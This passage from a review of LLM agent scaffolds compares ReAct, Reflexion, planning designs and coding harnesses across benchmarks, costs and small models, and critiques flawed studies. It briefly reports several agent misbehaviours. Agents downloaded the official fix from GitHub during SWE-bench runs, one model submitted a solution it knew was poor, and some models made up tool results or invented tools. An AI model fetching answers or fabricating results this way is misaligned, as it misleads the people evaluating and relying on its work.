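| Three runs, combined | 42.8 (35,400) | 66.7 (15,000) | 87.7 (13,900) |
| Reflexion, up to seven runs | 46.0 (46,600) | 78.4 (18,700) | 84.7 (5,700) |

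The Reflexion figures are too favourable because the scaffold stopped retrying as soon as the answer matched the answer key. A deployed agent has no answer key, so it would stop too early on some questions and retry others needlessly. The most expensive Reflexion runs were mostly on questions that the agent got wrong seven times.

Plain ReAct used the fewest tokens per correct answer on all three benchmarks, but the number of extra tokens needed for each additional correct answer varied widely. One revision on GSM8K needed about 10,000, or 0.8 cents if every token is priced as GPT-5.4 mini's uncached input. Reflexion on HotpotQA needed about 490,000, or 36 cents, even with the answer key. Voting on FEVER needed about 660,000, and its gain of 1.1 points was well within the variation between seeds.

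Simhadri attributes the difference to the kind of mistake. On GSM8K, the agent usually had everything it needed but made an error in reasoning, which a revision could correct. On HotpotQA, it often repeated searches without finding the necessary fact, which a revision without tools can't supply. This explanation is plausible, but the study has no plain CoT run for comparison, so the revision call may have helped on GSM8K only because the model solved the problem again without the ReAct format.

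### The smallest budget that pays

Planning and checking use tokens before the agent has produced any answer, so they can exhaust a small budget. In the test on financial questions described earlier, Nolasque and colleagues tried 14 budgets and found that the planned and checked system began to outscore the single call between 1,000 and 1,500 output-equivalent tokens. Neither system answered any question correctly at 250 or 500 tokens. At 42,000, the planned and checked system scored about 44% and the single call about 40%. The rule-based checker has no access to the right answer. It checks that the cited evidence exists, that the numbers come from it, and that the arithmetic, units, company and period are consistent. If a draft fails and the budget allows, the model writes another or uses the checker's findings to repair the first.

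With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the system produced a draft for only about one question in a hundred. With 1,500 tokens, it had room for one plan and one draft. The longer design therefore becomes the better choice at roughly the number of tokens needed to run its shortest complete version.

With 1,500 or 2,000 tokens, the rules allowed only one draft and no repairs, so a failed check couldn't lead to a better answer. The 3.4-point lead at 1,500 tokens therefore probably came mainly from planning the searches. The lead grew little when larger budgets allowed more drafts and repairs, so checking seems to have added a couple of points at most. At 8,000 tokens and above, the system wrote 1.4 drafts per question on average and used repairs on 12% to 19% of questions.

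The single call also improved with every increase in budget, even though its answer could never exceed 256 tokens. The extra money paid for more retrieved text. On questions like these, a developer with money to spend should compare making a second attempt with giving the first one more evidence.

### How well plain reasoning holds up

*Unifying Language Agent Algorithms with Graph-based Orchestration Engine for Reproducible Agent Research* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents AGORA, a common scaffold for comparing agent designs, and uses it to test them on three sets of maths problems. The models were of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o generation and included open models from Alibaba and Meta. Plain CoT had the best average score and used the fewest tokens. Tree of Thoughts used many more tokens and scored lower, as did a design in which the model writes a program to compute the answer. Small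 models often wrote faulty code or failed to follow the format that longer procedures required.

The set-up limits this result. Maths problems need no outside information, which favours CoT, and the Tree of Thoughts version kept only one candidate at each step. Keeping only one scored 45% on the Game of 24, while keeping more scored 74%.

Prompt wording also affected the scores. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of algebra questions, ReAct scored 34.25%. Splitting each thought and action into separate model calls raised this to 40.16%, and adding the sentence "You can take as many steps as needed" raised it to 64.57%. That sentence made a larger difference than most of the retrying and checking methods in Simhadri's comparison, and it needed no judge.

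## Do models trained to reason still need a scaffold?

A ReAct agent in 2022 wrote thoughts because its prompt contained examples of them, whereas a leading model in late 2026 reasons between tool calls because its developers trained it to. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls this change internalisation. Planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors increasingly come from training in interactive environments instead of from the scaffold's prompts. Users of the leading models can usually choose how much reasoning to allow.

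### From a prompted thought to a trained one

Trained reasoning has the same place in the loop as a ReAct thought and differs mainly in how developers control it. A ReAct prompt sets the form of each thought, often a sentence or two. With a reasoning model, the developer sets an effort level or a token limit, and the model's training determines the rest. The scaffold still controls whether earlier reasoning stays in the context or is removed to make room for newer text.

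In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a computer-use agent, which operates ordinary software by reading screenshots, clicking and typing, to write thoughts like those a ReAct prompt asks for. They prompted GPT-5.5 to write one line beginning "Thought:" at each step and kept the trajectories that passed an automatic check. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on these trajectories, once with the thoughts and once without them.

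| Success of Qwen3.5-4B (%) | Desktop | Browser | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, reasoning off | 22.6 | 4.4 | 14.6 |
| Before training, reasoning on | 27.1 | 14.8 | 13.9 |
| Trained without the thoughts | 37.2 | 48.7 | 21.4 |
| Trained with the thoughts | 44.8 | 60.0 | 26.8 |

More than half of the improvement on each platform came from the trajectories without their thoughts, and the thoughts added another 5 to 11 points. The benefit also depended on which model wrote the thoughts, as including Qwen3.5-27B's native reasoning in its desktop trajectories added less than a point.

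### What the scaffold still does

However well a model reasons, it still needs a program to run its tools. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and found the same seven jobs in nearly all of them:

- running the loop and deciding when to stop;
- communicating with the model's provider, including caching;
- defining and executing the tools;
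- choosing what stays in the context window;
- enforcing permissions and confining risky commands;
- starting and coordinating further agents;
- letting users add their own tools and instructions.

The scaffold's remaining jobs don't include writing the model's thoughts for it, and they can take little code. mini-SWE-agent, a research scaffold for coding, handles all of them except coordinating other agents in about 100 lines of Python, with one tool (a command line), a history that only grows, and limits on steps and cost. Larger scaffolds do more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools, and OpenAI's Codex can have a second model review permission requests and uses the operating system to confine commands. Barbaste and colleagues argue that large scaffolds differ from the small one mainly in safety, recovery, cost control and ease of extension, and much less in how many tasks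 they complete.

### What extra reasoning buys inside an agent

Early reasoning models were much better than ordinary models at planning, but some were poor at using tools. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds inside ReAct. DeepSeek-R1 wrote correct plans for 94% of problems and GPT-4o for 20%. On a test of calling tools with the right inputs, GPT-4o scored 89% and DeepSeek-R1 only 16%, apparently because it made up data when it had no real result. Not all reasoning models had this weakness, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% on the same test.

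In the same researchers' tests, adding *Reflexion* raised scores by about 15 points for reasoning models and 13 for ordinary ones, averaged over nine kinds of task. These results don't fit well with their claim that reasoning models gained less, which they suggested might be because those models already checked their own work.

In the newer computer-use study, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks with different amounts of reasoning. The table averages their scores over three desktop, two browser and four mobile benchmarks. It leaves out WebArena, which they ran at only one setting.

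| Success (%) | Reasoning | Desktop | Browser | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 31.0 | 71.9 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 58.8 | 81.6 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Extra high | 57.4 | 80.7 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 42.7 | 76.3 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 62.4 | 81.1 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 66.8 | 81.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 25.7 | 60.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 28.5 | 58.5 | 40.3 |
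| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 32.9 | 60.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | On | 26.6 | 61.1 | 62.4 |

Going from no reasoning to medium reasoning raised the GPT models' scores by 5 to 28 points. Extra-high effort added little more, except for GPT-5.6 Sol on desktop tasks. The GPT models also took more steps when they reasoned, because they checked their work before finishing. With reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B gained 15 points on mobile tasks but lost 6 on desktop tasks, where its runs were 53% shorter. It may have stopped too soon, although the researchers don't establish this.

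Most of these scores come from one run per task, so gaps of a few points mean little. The large gains may be partly due to models doing badly when a setting removes something their training relied on. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, ran only at medium effort.

Reasoning also takes time. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked agents for 500 specific figures, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter. The agents could search the web and query a structured financial database.

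| Model | Accuracy, base setting (%) | Accuracy, more reasoning (%) | Median time, base (s) | Median time, more reasoning (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.2 | 89.2 | 9.9 | 31.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.8 | 86.0 | 19.6 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.0 | 90.8 | 21.2 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.6 | 90.6 | 36.9 | 44.5 |

Extra reasoning made runs 1.2 to 3.2 times as long and raised accuracy by 2.8 to 9.0 points. The researchers estimate that only differences above about five points clearly exceed chance, so GPT-5.2's gain is the only firm one. They traced it to how GPT-5.2 used the database. At the base setting, it searched for the right data series about once per question, compared with 1.8 times for Opus 4.5. With extra reasoning, GPT-5.2 searched only slightly more often but chose more carefully among the results.

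Access to the database mattered much more than reasoning. Without reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered 23% of the questions using web search alone and 88% with the database. Both authors work for Daloopa, which owns the database, and their questions come from it, so this comparison favours their product. The comparison of reasoning settings is less exposed to that problem, but Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off completely, so its base setting was only a lower level of reasoning.

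### The GAIA experiment

These studies varied the reasoning and kept the scaffold fixed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did the opposite, and published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data. The experiment used 139 GAIA questions with public answers, 53 from the easiest of the benchmark's three levels and 86 from the middle one. Five models attempted each question three times under three scaffolds:

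- **ReAct**, in the standard version supplied with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.
- **Planner-actor-rater**, in which one model call writes a short plan, an actor carries it out with tools, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back for a revised plan.
- **Plan-then-execute**, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it with tools, starting from a fresh prompt.

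The same model played every role within a run. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. The table excludes the 314 runs that failed because of one fault at a model provider.

| Accuracy (%) | Level 1: ReAct | Level 1: planner-actor-rater | Level 1: plan-then-execute | Level 2: ReAct | Level 2: planner-actor-rater | Level 2: plan-then-execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
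| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

The choice of scaffold mattered most for Opus 4.7 at Level 2, where the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 4 points at Level 1 and 6 at Level 2. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less to stronger models. That held among the Claude models at Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, but not at Level 2. Starace also predicted that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents. Only one of ten comparisons supported this, and it no longer did after Starace removed the runs with the provider fault. Only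 16 questions had such documents, so this was a weak test.

ReAct used more tool calls, tokens and time than the other two designs. Averaged over the five models at Level 2, it made 22.0 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for plan-then-execute. It wrote 4,800 tokens, compared with 3,100 and 2,900, and took 151 seconds, compared with 115 and 93.

ReAct also recovered from errors less often. When a tool call failed, 38% of ReAct attempts still ended in a correct answer, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for plan-then-execute. Some of that difference reflects ReAct's lower overall accuracy. Raters may also help by catching errors, and written plans by remaining usable after a failed step, but Starace tested neither explanation.

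Gemini 3.1 Pro with plan-then-execute had the lowest cost per correct answer, at $0.14 on Level 1 and $0.23 on Level 2, where it was also the most accurate combination. GPT-5.5 with the same scaffold cost $0.17 and $0.29. The most expensive combination was Sonnet 4.6 with planner-actor-rater, at $1.20 on Level 2, or $0.97 without the runs that hit the provider fault. Although Sonnet is a cheaper model than Opus, it cost more per correct answer on Level 1 with ReAct ($0.44 versus $0.24) because it used more tokens and failed more often.

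### How far to trust the 28 points

Three flaws make it hard to credit the gap to the order of planning and acting.

Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own software library didn't recognise, and all 314 affected runs used Claude models with one of the two structured scaffolds. Leaving these runs out gives the 28-point gap for Opus, while counting them as wrong answers gives 14 points. Leaving them out probably overstates the gap, because the error appeared when Inspect had trimmed earlier web addresses from a long context, and long runs tend to be on harder questions. The real gap probably lies between the two figures. The choice of method also determines whether Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 did better with planner-actor-rater at Level 2.

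ReAct also had different tools: it browsed the web page by page, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace warns that every comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Browsing may also explain some of the extra tool calls, since each click is a separate call. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools and differed by only 1.3 points on Opus at Level 2, so differences in tools could account for much of the 28 points. The gap between these two scaffolds was larger on Haiku, where planner-actor-rater beat plan-then-execute by 26 points, and on Gemini, where it lost by 11.

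The third flaw, and the most relevant to reasoning models, is that the final runs had reasoning turned off. The registered plan was to turn it on for every model that supports it, but early trials showed unpredictable costs. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may help more when the model can't plan in its own reasoning. Some models may still have reasoned, because the scaffold sent no reasoning setting, which could leave a provider's default in force. Kim and Huang found that Gemini 3 Pro always reasons a little, and if Gemini 3.1 Pro does too, it had an advantage over the Claude models. The experiment shows that scaffolds can matter to strong models with reasoning off, but not how much they matter with reasoning on.

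### Swapping scaffolds on coding tasks

Coding provides more evidence on models that do reason, because companies sell competing scaffolds for the same models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a widely quoted comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks under a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% under Claude Code. Under SEAL, the six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9%, so changing the scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score by about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six.

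The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a software vendor, and they don't show how much a score would change if the same agent ran again. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a test in which ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points. It also cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Some published gaps between scaffolds may therefore reflect how carefully someone set up the test.

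Liu and Han therefore compared each scaffold swap with a plain rerun. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source coding agent OpenCode. The table shows the four models they ran on the larger of two task sets, with results averaged for any combination they ran twice.

| Success (%) | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
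| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.9 | 69.7 | 66.6 |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent the least. On the 45 hardest tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in each of three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. For the typical model, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as running the same scaffold again.

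Two combinations were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it doesn't continue a response that has reached the output limit. On the 45 hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 in both of its runs, against 21 and 20 for mini-SWE-agent. A scaffold can therefore make a large difference for one model without being better in general. A test with only 45 tasks would miss a gap of a dozen points about half the time.

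In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off the network. Comparisons that allow web access may partly measure how easily each scaffold lets an agent find the answer.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reached a similar result on longer tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these products with METR's own general scaffolds, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe. Before every action, Triframe uses one model call to suggest a strategy, several to propose actions and others to rate them.

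When the evaluator repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct on Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe on GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The transcripts suggest why a polished product might not do better on such tests. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though no user was present to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR notes that people usually check on these products as they work, while its tests run without any human input. METR also tested Codex with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, and the latter may suit Codex better.

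### Where scaffolds still differ for strong models

mini-SWE-agent's results with strong models don't mean that all scaffolds cost the same. For some models in Liu and Han's study, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, while for another it cost three to four times as much. The causes match the three quantities in the cost formula: the fixed prompt sent with each step, the history the scaffold keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. A scaffold that sends little text at each step can still use the most tokens if the model needs more steps.

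In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the open model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a small scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in each of the three scaffolds tested. mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds, which left agents waiting on background jobs.

Scaffolds also tend to fail in different ways. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. With both models, failures in Goose tended to be reasoning errors, OpenHands tended to run out of turns or miss a check, and OpenCode sat idle until its time ran out. Idling matters to a person waiting for the result even when the success rate is the same.

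A minimal scaffold can also perform nearly as well as a larger one on harder tasks. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenCode solved 34.3% of 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks and the simpler mini-SWE-agent solved 33.7%, a difference of two tasks.

### Small models

The results change for models small enough to run on a home computer. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested five scaffolds on 18 tasks that each required the agent to produce finished files. The four models had between 0.75 and 4.7 billion weights and ran with reasoning turned off. A program scored the files from 0 to 1 and ignored what the agent wrote about its work. Wang and Huang built both the tasks and Mingbird, the scaffold that performed best.

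| Mean score | Mingbird | Pi | OpenCode | Goose | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion weights | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

mini-SWE-agent, which did as well as the large products with Opus 5.5, scored close to zero with the two smallest models, because they couldn't keep to its reply format. Small models also often stopped without doing the work. Of 357 usable runs, 127 left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, with no error to alert the user.

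Mingbird's central idea was to run six checks before accepting a model's claim to have finished. When Wang and Huang switched these checks off, the scores hardly changed or rose slightly. A simpler rule, which blocks a model from repeating the same action, had a much larger effect. Without it, the smallest model's score fell by 0.41 and the model left no files on eight of the 18 tasks. Yao and colleagues had described the same kind of repetition in the first ReAct agents.

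The exact scores are less reliable than the ranking. Mingbird with the smallest model scored 0.66, 0.50 and 0.43 in three sets of runs with the same settings. Wang and Huang specified four comparisons with Goose in advance, and two of them, at the smallest and largest model sizes, were statistically significant after correction.

### Why training may not absorb a scaffold

Training may not be able to move everything a scaffold contributes into the model, even if it can move reasoning there from the prompt. A developer could record a model working inside a good scaffold and train the same model to reproduce the records without the scaffold. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) argue in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that this can fail for a reason that more data won't fix.

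Their example is a path-finding problem. A puzzle has n possible positions, and legal moves lead from some positions to others. The task is to decide whether any series of moves leads from the start to the goal. In the scaffolded version, the model answers only one kind of question: is there a legal move from this position to that one? The scaffold does the searching:

1. It puts the start on a list of positions to explore.
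2. It takes a position from the list, asks the model which others it leads to, and adds any it hasn't seen before.
3. It answers yes if the goal turns up, and no if the list runs out.

With 1,000 positions, this takes at most about a million questions (n²), each as easy as looking up an entry in a table.

A trained student has to reach the same answer from a description of the whole puzzle, using a fixed number of layers. Earlier theoretical work showed that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such a model can only solve problems in the class TC⁰ if its size grows no faster than a power of the input length n. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with the same limits on depth and size can solve using gates that count how many of their inputs are on. A short chain of thought, with a length proportional to log n, doesn't let the model solve problems outside this class.

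The path-finding problem is one of the hardest in another class, NL, and most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NL. If they are right, no student of this kind can solve every such puzzle, whatever data it is trained on. The scaffold avoids this limit because it calls the model many times and keeps the list of positions outside the model.

The theorem concerns solving every possible puzzle, so a student could still do well on most of the ones it meets in practice. A student allowed to write a long enough chain of thought can also get around the limit by carrying out the search in its own text, and reasoning models learn to write long chains.

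The experiments fit this account. The researchers trained very small models on nested brackets and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and gave them scaffolds that searched and backtracked. Students of the same size trained on the scaffold's records did worse than the scaffolded model, even with more records, longer training or other record formats. Larger students caught up, as did a student with a longer chain of thought in a separate test on arithmetic. When the scaffold only deleted the last few tokens after an error and tried again, a student of the same size could match it on the kind of problem the student had trained on.

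The same pattern appeared with a pretrained model on competition maths. Qwen3-1.7B solved 43.6% of the problems inside a scaffold that made 85 calls to draft and combine solutions. After training on the scaffold's records, the same model levelled off at about 36% when answering in a single pass. Letting training adjust more of the model's weights added 2.2 points, and starting from a model with 4 billion weights closed the gap. This result supports the theory less strongly than the experiments with models trained from scratch, because the larger model may have been better at maths to begin with.

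## Is there a best design, and can it be chosen task by task?

Most of the experiments described so far compare two or three designs on a few kinds of task. Finding one best design would require comparing many designs on many kinds of task, with the same models and tools throughout. In *Select-then-Solve* (April 2026), Zhou and colleagues ran such a comparison and then tried to predict the best design for each task in advance.

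### Six designs on ten benchmarks

They tested direct answering, CoT, ReAct, plan-then-execute, reflection and ReCode, which builds its answer as a program. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-30B. Each model attempted the same 761 tasks once with each design, for a total of roughly 18,000 completed runs. Direct answering and CoT had no tools, while the other four designs had the same web search and Python interpreter.

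| GPT-5, success (%) | Direct | CoT | ReAct | Plan-then-execute | Reflection | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 85 | 70 | 86 | 35 | 85 | 95 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 86 | 84 | 80 | 75 | 69 | 86 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 90 | 87 | 87 | 90 | 75 | 88 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 62 | 58 | 70 | 69 | 67 | 61 |
| Natural Questions (single facts) | 37 | 26 | 27 | 27 | 29 | 35 |
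| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 88 | 89 | 89 | 83 | 85 | 84 |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 20 | 16 | 26 | 22 | 22 | 20 |
| GAIA (web and tool use) | 28 | 40 | 72 | 68 | 58 | 38 |
| SEAL (recent events) | 16 | 34 | 28 | 48 | 46 | 10 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| *Tokens, direct answering = 1* | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 2.8 |

The best design depends on the benchmark. ReAct raised GPT-5's score on GAIA from 28% to 72%, and plan-then-execute tripled its score on SEAL. Both benchmarks require facts that the model usually has to look up. On MATH500, AIME, Natural Questions and MMLU, no design beat direct answering by more than a point.

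One GAIA question asks for the first name of a character played by the actor who was Ray in the Polish version of *Everybody Loves Raymond*, but in another series. Direct answering, CoT and ReCode gave three different wrong names. ReAct, plan-then-execute and reflection all found the right one, after seven, five and three tool calls. Tools didn't always help. Asked which country was the second-largest rice producer in 2023, GPT-5 answered India from memory. ReAct and plan-then-execute found that it was China, but the reflection agent made ten tool calls and still answered India. On one HLE problem in knot theory, all six designs gave the same wrong number and used about 295,000 tokens in total.

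In this study, plan-then-execute used more tokens than ReAct, the opposite of the worked cost example. The model carried out its plan in a tool loop instead of reading all the results once, so it probably re-read both the plan and its history at each step.

### Scores that look like faults

Some of the scores are hard to explain by the model's reasoning. Gemini solved 82% of the MATH500 problems by direct answering but 12% with ReAct, 15% with reflection and 25% with plan-then-execute. It is more likely that the scoring program often failed to find the answer in the output of the tool-using designs than that access to Python lowered the score by as much as 70 points. Qwen3-Max with reflection scored 10% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Qwen3-30B solved 18% of the HumanEval problems by direct answering and 96% with ReCode, a design whose output format Zhou and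 colleagues say they had to fix.

The same doubt applies to the study's main example of harm from reasoning, the drop in GPT-5's HumanEval score from 85% to 70% with CoT. Zhou and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning makes the code worse, but a formatting problem would explain these results at least as well. CoT raised the other three models' scores on the same problems by 9 to 46 points, and GPT-5 scored 86% with ReAct, which also involves written reasoning.

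These faults also affect the overall ranking. If Gemini with ReAct had matched direct answering on the two maths benchmarks, its score over all 761 tasks would have been about 61% instead of 49%. ReAct would then have beaten CoT, which the study lists as Gemini's best design at 56.1%. Broken scores make every fixed design look worse, which exaggerates the benefit of switching between designs.

### Does each model have its own best design?

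*AgentArch* (Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma, 2025) compared 18 configurations on six models and two workplace tasks, with 60 requests each. Agents handled employees' requests for time off with eight tools in the simpler task and routed customer requests with 31 tools in the harder one. An attempt succeeded only if the agent used the right tools with the right inputs and reached the right decision. The researchers repeated the attempts, so a lucky run affects the results less than in *Select-then-Solve*.

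The configurations differed in four ways. Either one agent did everything or a coordinator gave work to specialist agents, which in some versions could also contact one another. The agents used either ReAct or plain function calling, which is close to the act-only design. They saw either the full history or summaries of it. Some also had "thinking tools", which let the model write a thought as an action and only return the text it wrote.

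| Model | Best configuration on time-off requests | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | One agent, function calling | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Coordinator and specialists, function calling | 68.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Coordinator and specialists, function calling | 67.1 |
| o3-mini | One agent, function calling | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | Coordinator and specialists, function calling | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | One agent, ReAct | 12.2 |

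The best configuration also changed with the task. On customer requests, o3-mini reached 22.3% with a coordinator and at most 2% as a single agent, whereas on time-off requests it did better as a single agent. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse pattern. It did best as a single agent on customer requests, at 35.3%, the highest score any model reached on that task.

Function calling usually beat ReAct, but the ReAct prompt was unusual. It asked the model to write each tool call together with its expected result, and its template allowed several such steps in one response. This may help explain why every model except GPT-4o invented tools or agents only under ReAct. Written reasoning can still help, since thinking tools raised GPT-4.1's score on time-off requests from 48.5% to 70.8%. They hardly helped o3-mini, which already reasons before it acts, and made little difference to any model on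 the harder task.

When a developer tests 18 configurations and keeps the best, part of its score will be luck, especially with only 60 requests. But some of the gaps between configurations are far too large for luck to explain. GPT-4.1-mini's scores on time-off requests ranged from 4.6% to 67.1%, and its best score was close to that of the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.

### Do weak or strong models gain more?

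Zhou and colleagues conclude that structure mainly makes up for what a model can't do alone, so weaker models should gain more from it. But in the GAIA scaffold experiment, Starace found that the strongest Claude model gained most on the harder questions.

Part of the evidence for the first claim is weak. The HumanEval scores used for Qwen3-30B look like the result of a formatting fault. On MATH500, the published table shows direct answering as the best design for both Qwen3-30B and GPT-5, so the gap between direct answering and the best design is zero for both models and does not shrink from 23 points to zero, as claimed.

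The two findings are easier to reconcile if the gain has separate parts. Suppose a model solves a share p of the tasks without a design. The design repairs a share r of the failures and spoils a share b of the successes. Then

gain = r × (1 − p) − b × p

A strong model has fewer failures to repair, which limits how much a design can add on easy tasks. GPT-5 got 88% of the MMLU questions right by answering directly, so no design could add more than 12 points. On hard tasks even a strong model fails often, and the gain depends more on r, how well the model uses the help. The last column of the table below shows the net share of failures that the added design removed on GAIA. The first four rows compare direct answering with ReAct, and the last three compare ReAct with planner-actor-rater on Level 2 questions.

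| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 72 | 44 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 70 | 26 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 18 | 56 | 38 | 46 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 28 | 16 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 28 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 22 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 19 | 28 |

In both experiments, the weakest model had the most failures to repair and repaired the smallest share of them. The Claude rows exclude runs that hit a provider fault. Counting those runs as wrong lowers the figures to 32% for Opus and 16% for Haiku but keeps their order. The Claude comparison also changes both the scaffold and the tools, and GPT-5.5 gained only 1.5 points, which doesn't fit the pattern. Starace therefore thinks the benefit depends more on model family than on model strength.

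A strong model may therefore gain little from being told to reason step by step, but it may gain more from a search tool than a weak model would.

### Choosing with hindsight

Since the best design varies, choosing a design for each task might beat using one design for all of them. To estimate the possible gain, Zhou and colleagues counted a task as solved if any design other than direct answering had solved it. This is the score of a chooser who already knows the results. It was higher than the best fixed design's score by 12.4 points for GPT-5, 19.1 for Gemini, 21.6 for Qwen3-Max and 24.1 for Qwen3-30B. They report an average gain of 17.1 points, although these four figures average 19.3.

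The hindsight score rewards luck as well as good choices. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, separates the two for a choice among models, and the same reasoning applies to designs. Let p₁ to pₖ be the chances that each of k designs solves a particular task. Someone who has to choose one design in advance can do no better than

R = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ)

If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

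U = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

If five designs each independently solve a task half the time, R is 50% and U is 97%. Looking back, we can nearly always find one that worked, even though none suits the task better than the others.

The same thing happens over a whole benchmark. Suppose that, whichever design it uses, a model always solves 50% of the tasks, never solves 30%, and has an even chance on each of the other 20%. Every design scores 60% on average. Picking the best of five designs for each task in hindsight gives 69.4%, although picking in advance would not raise the score.

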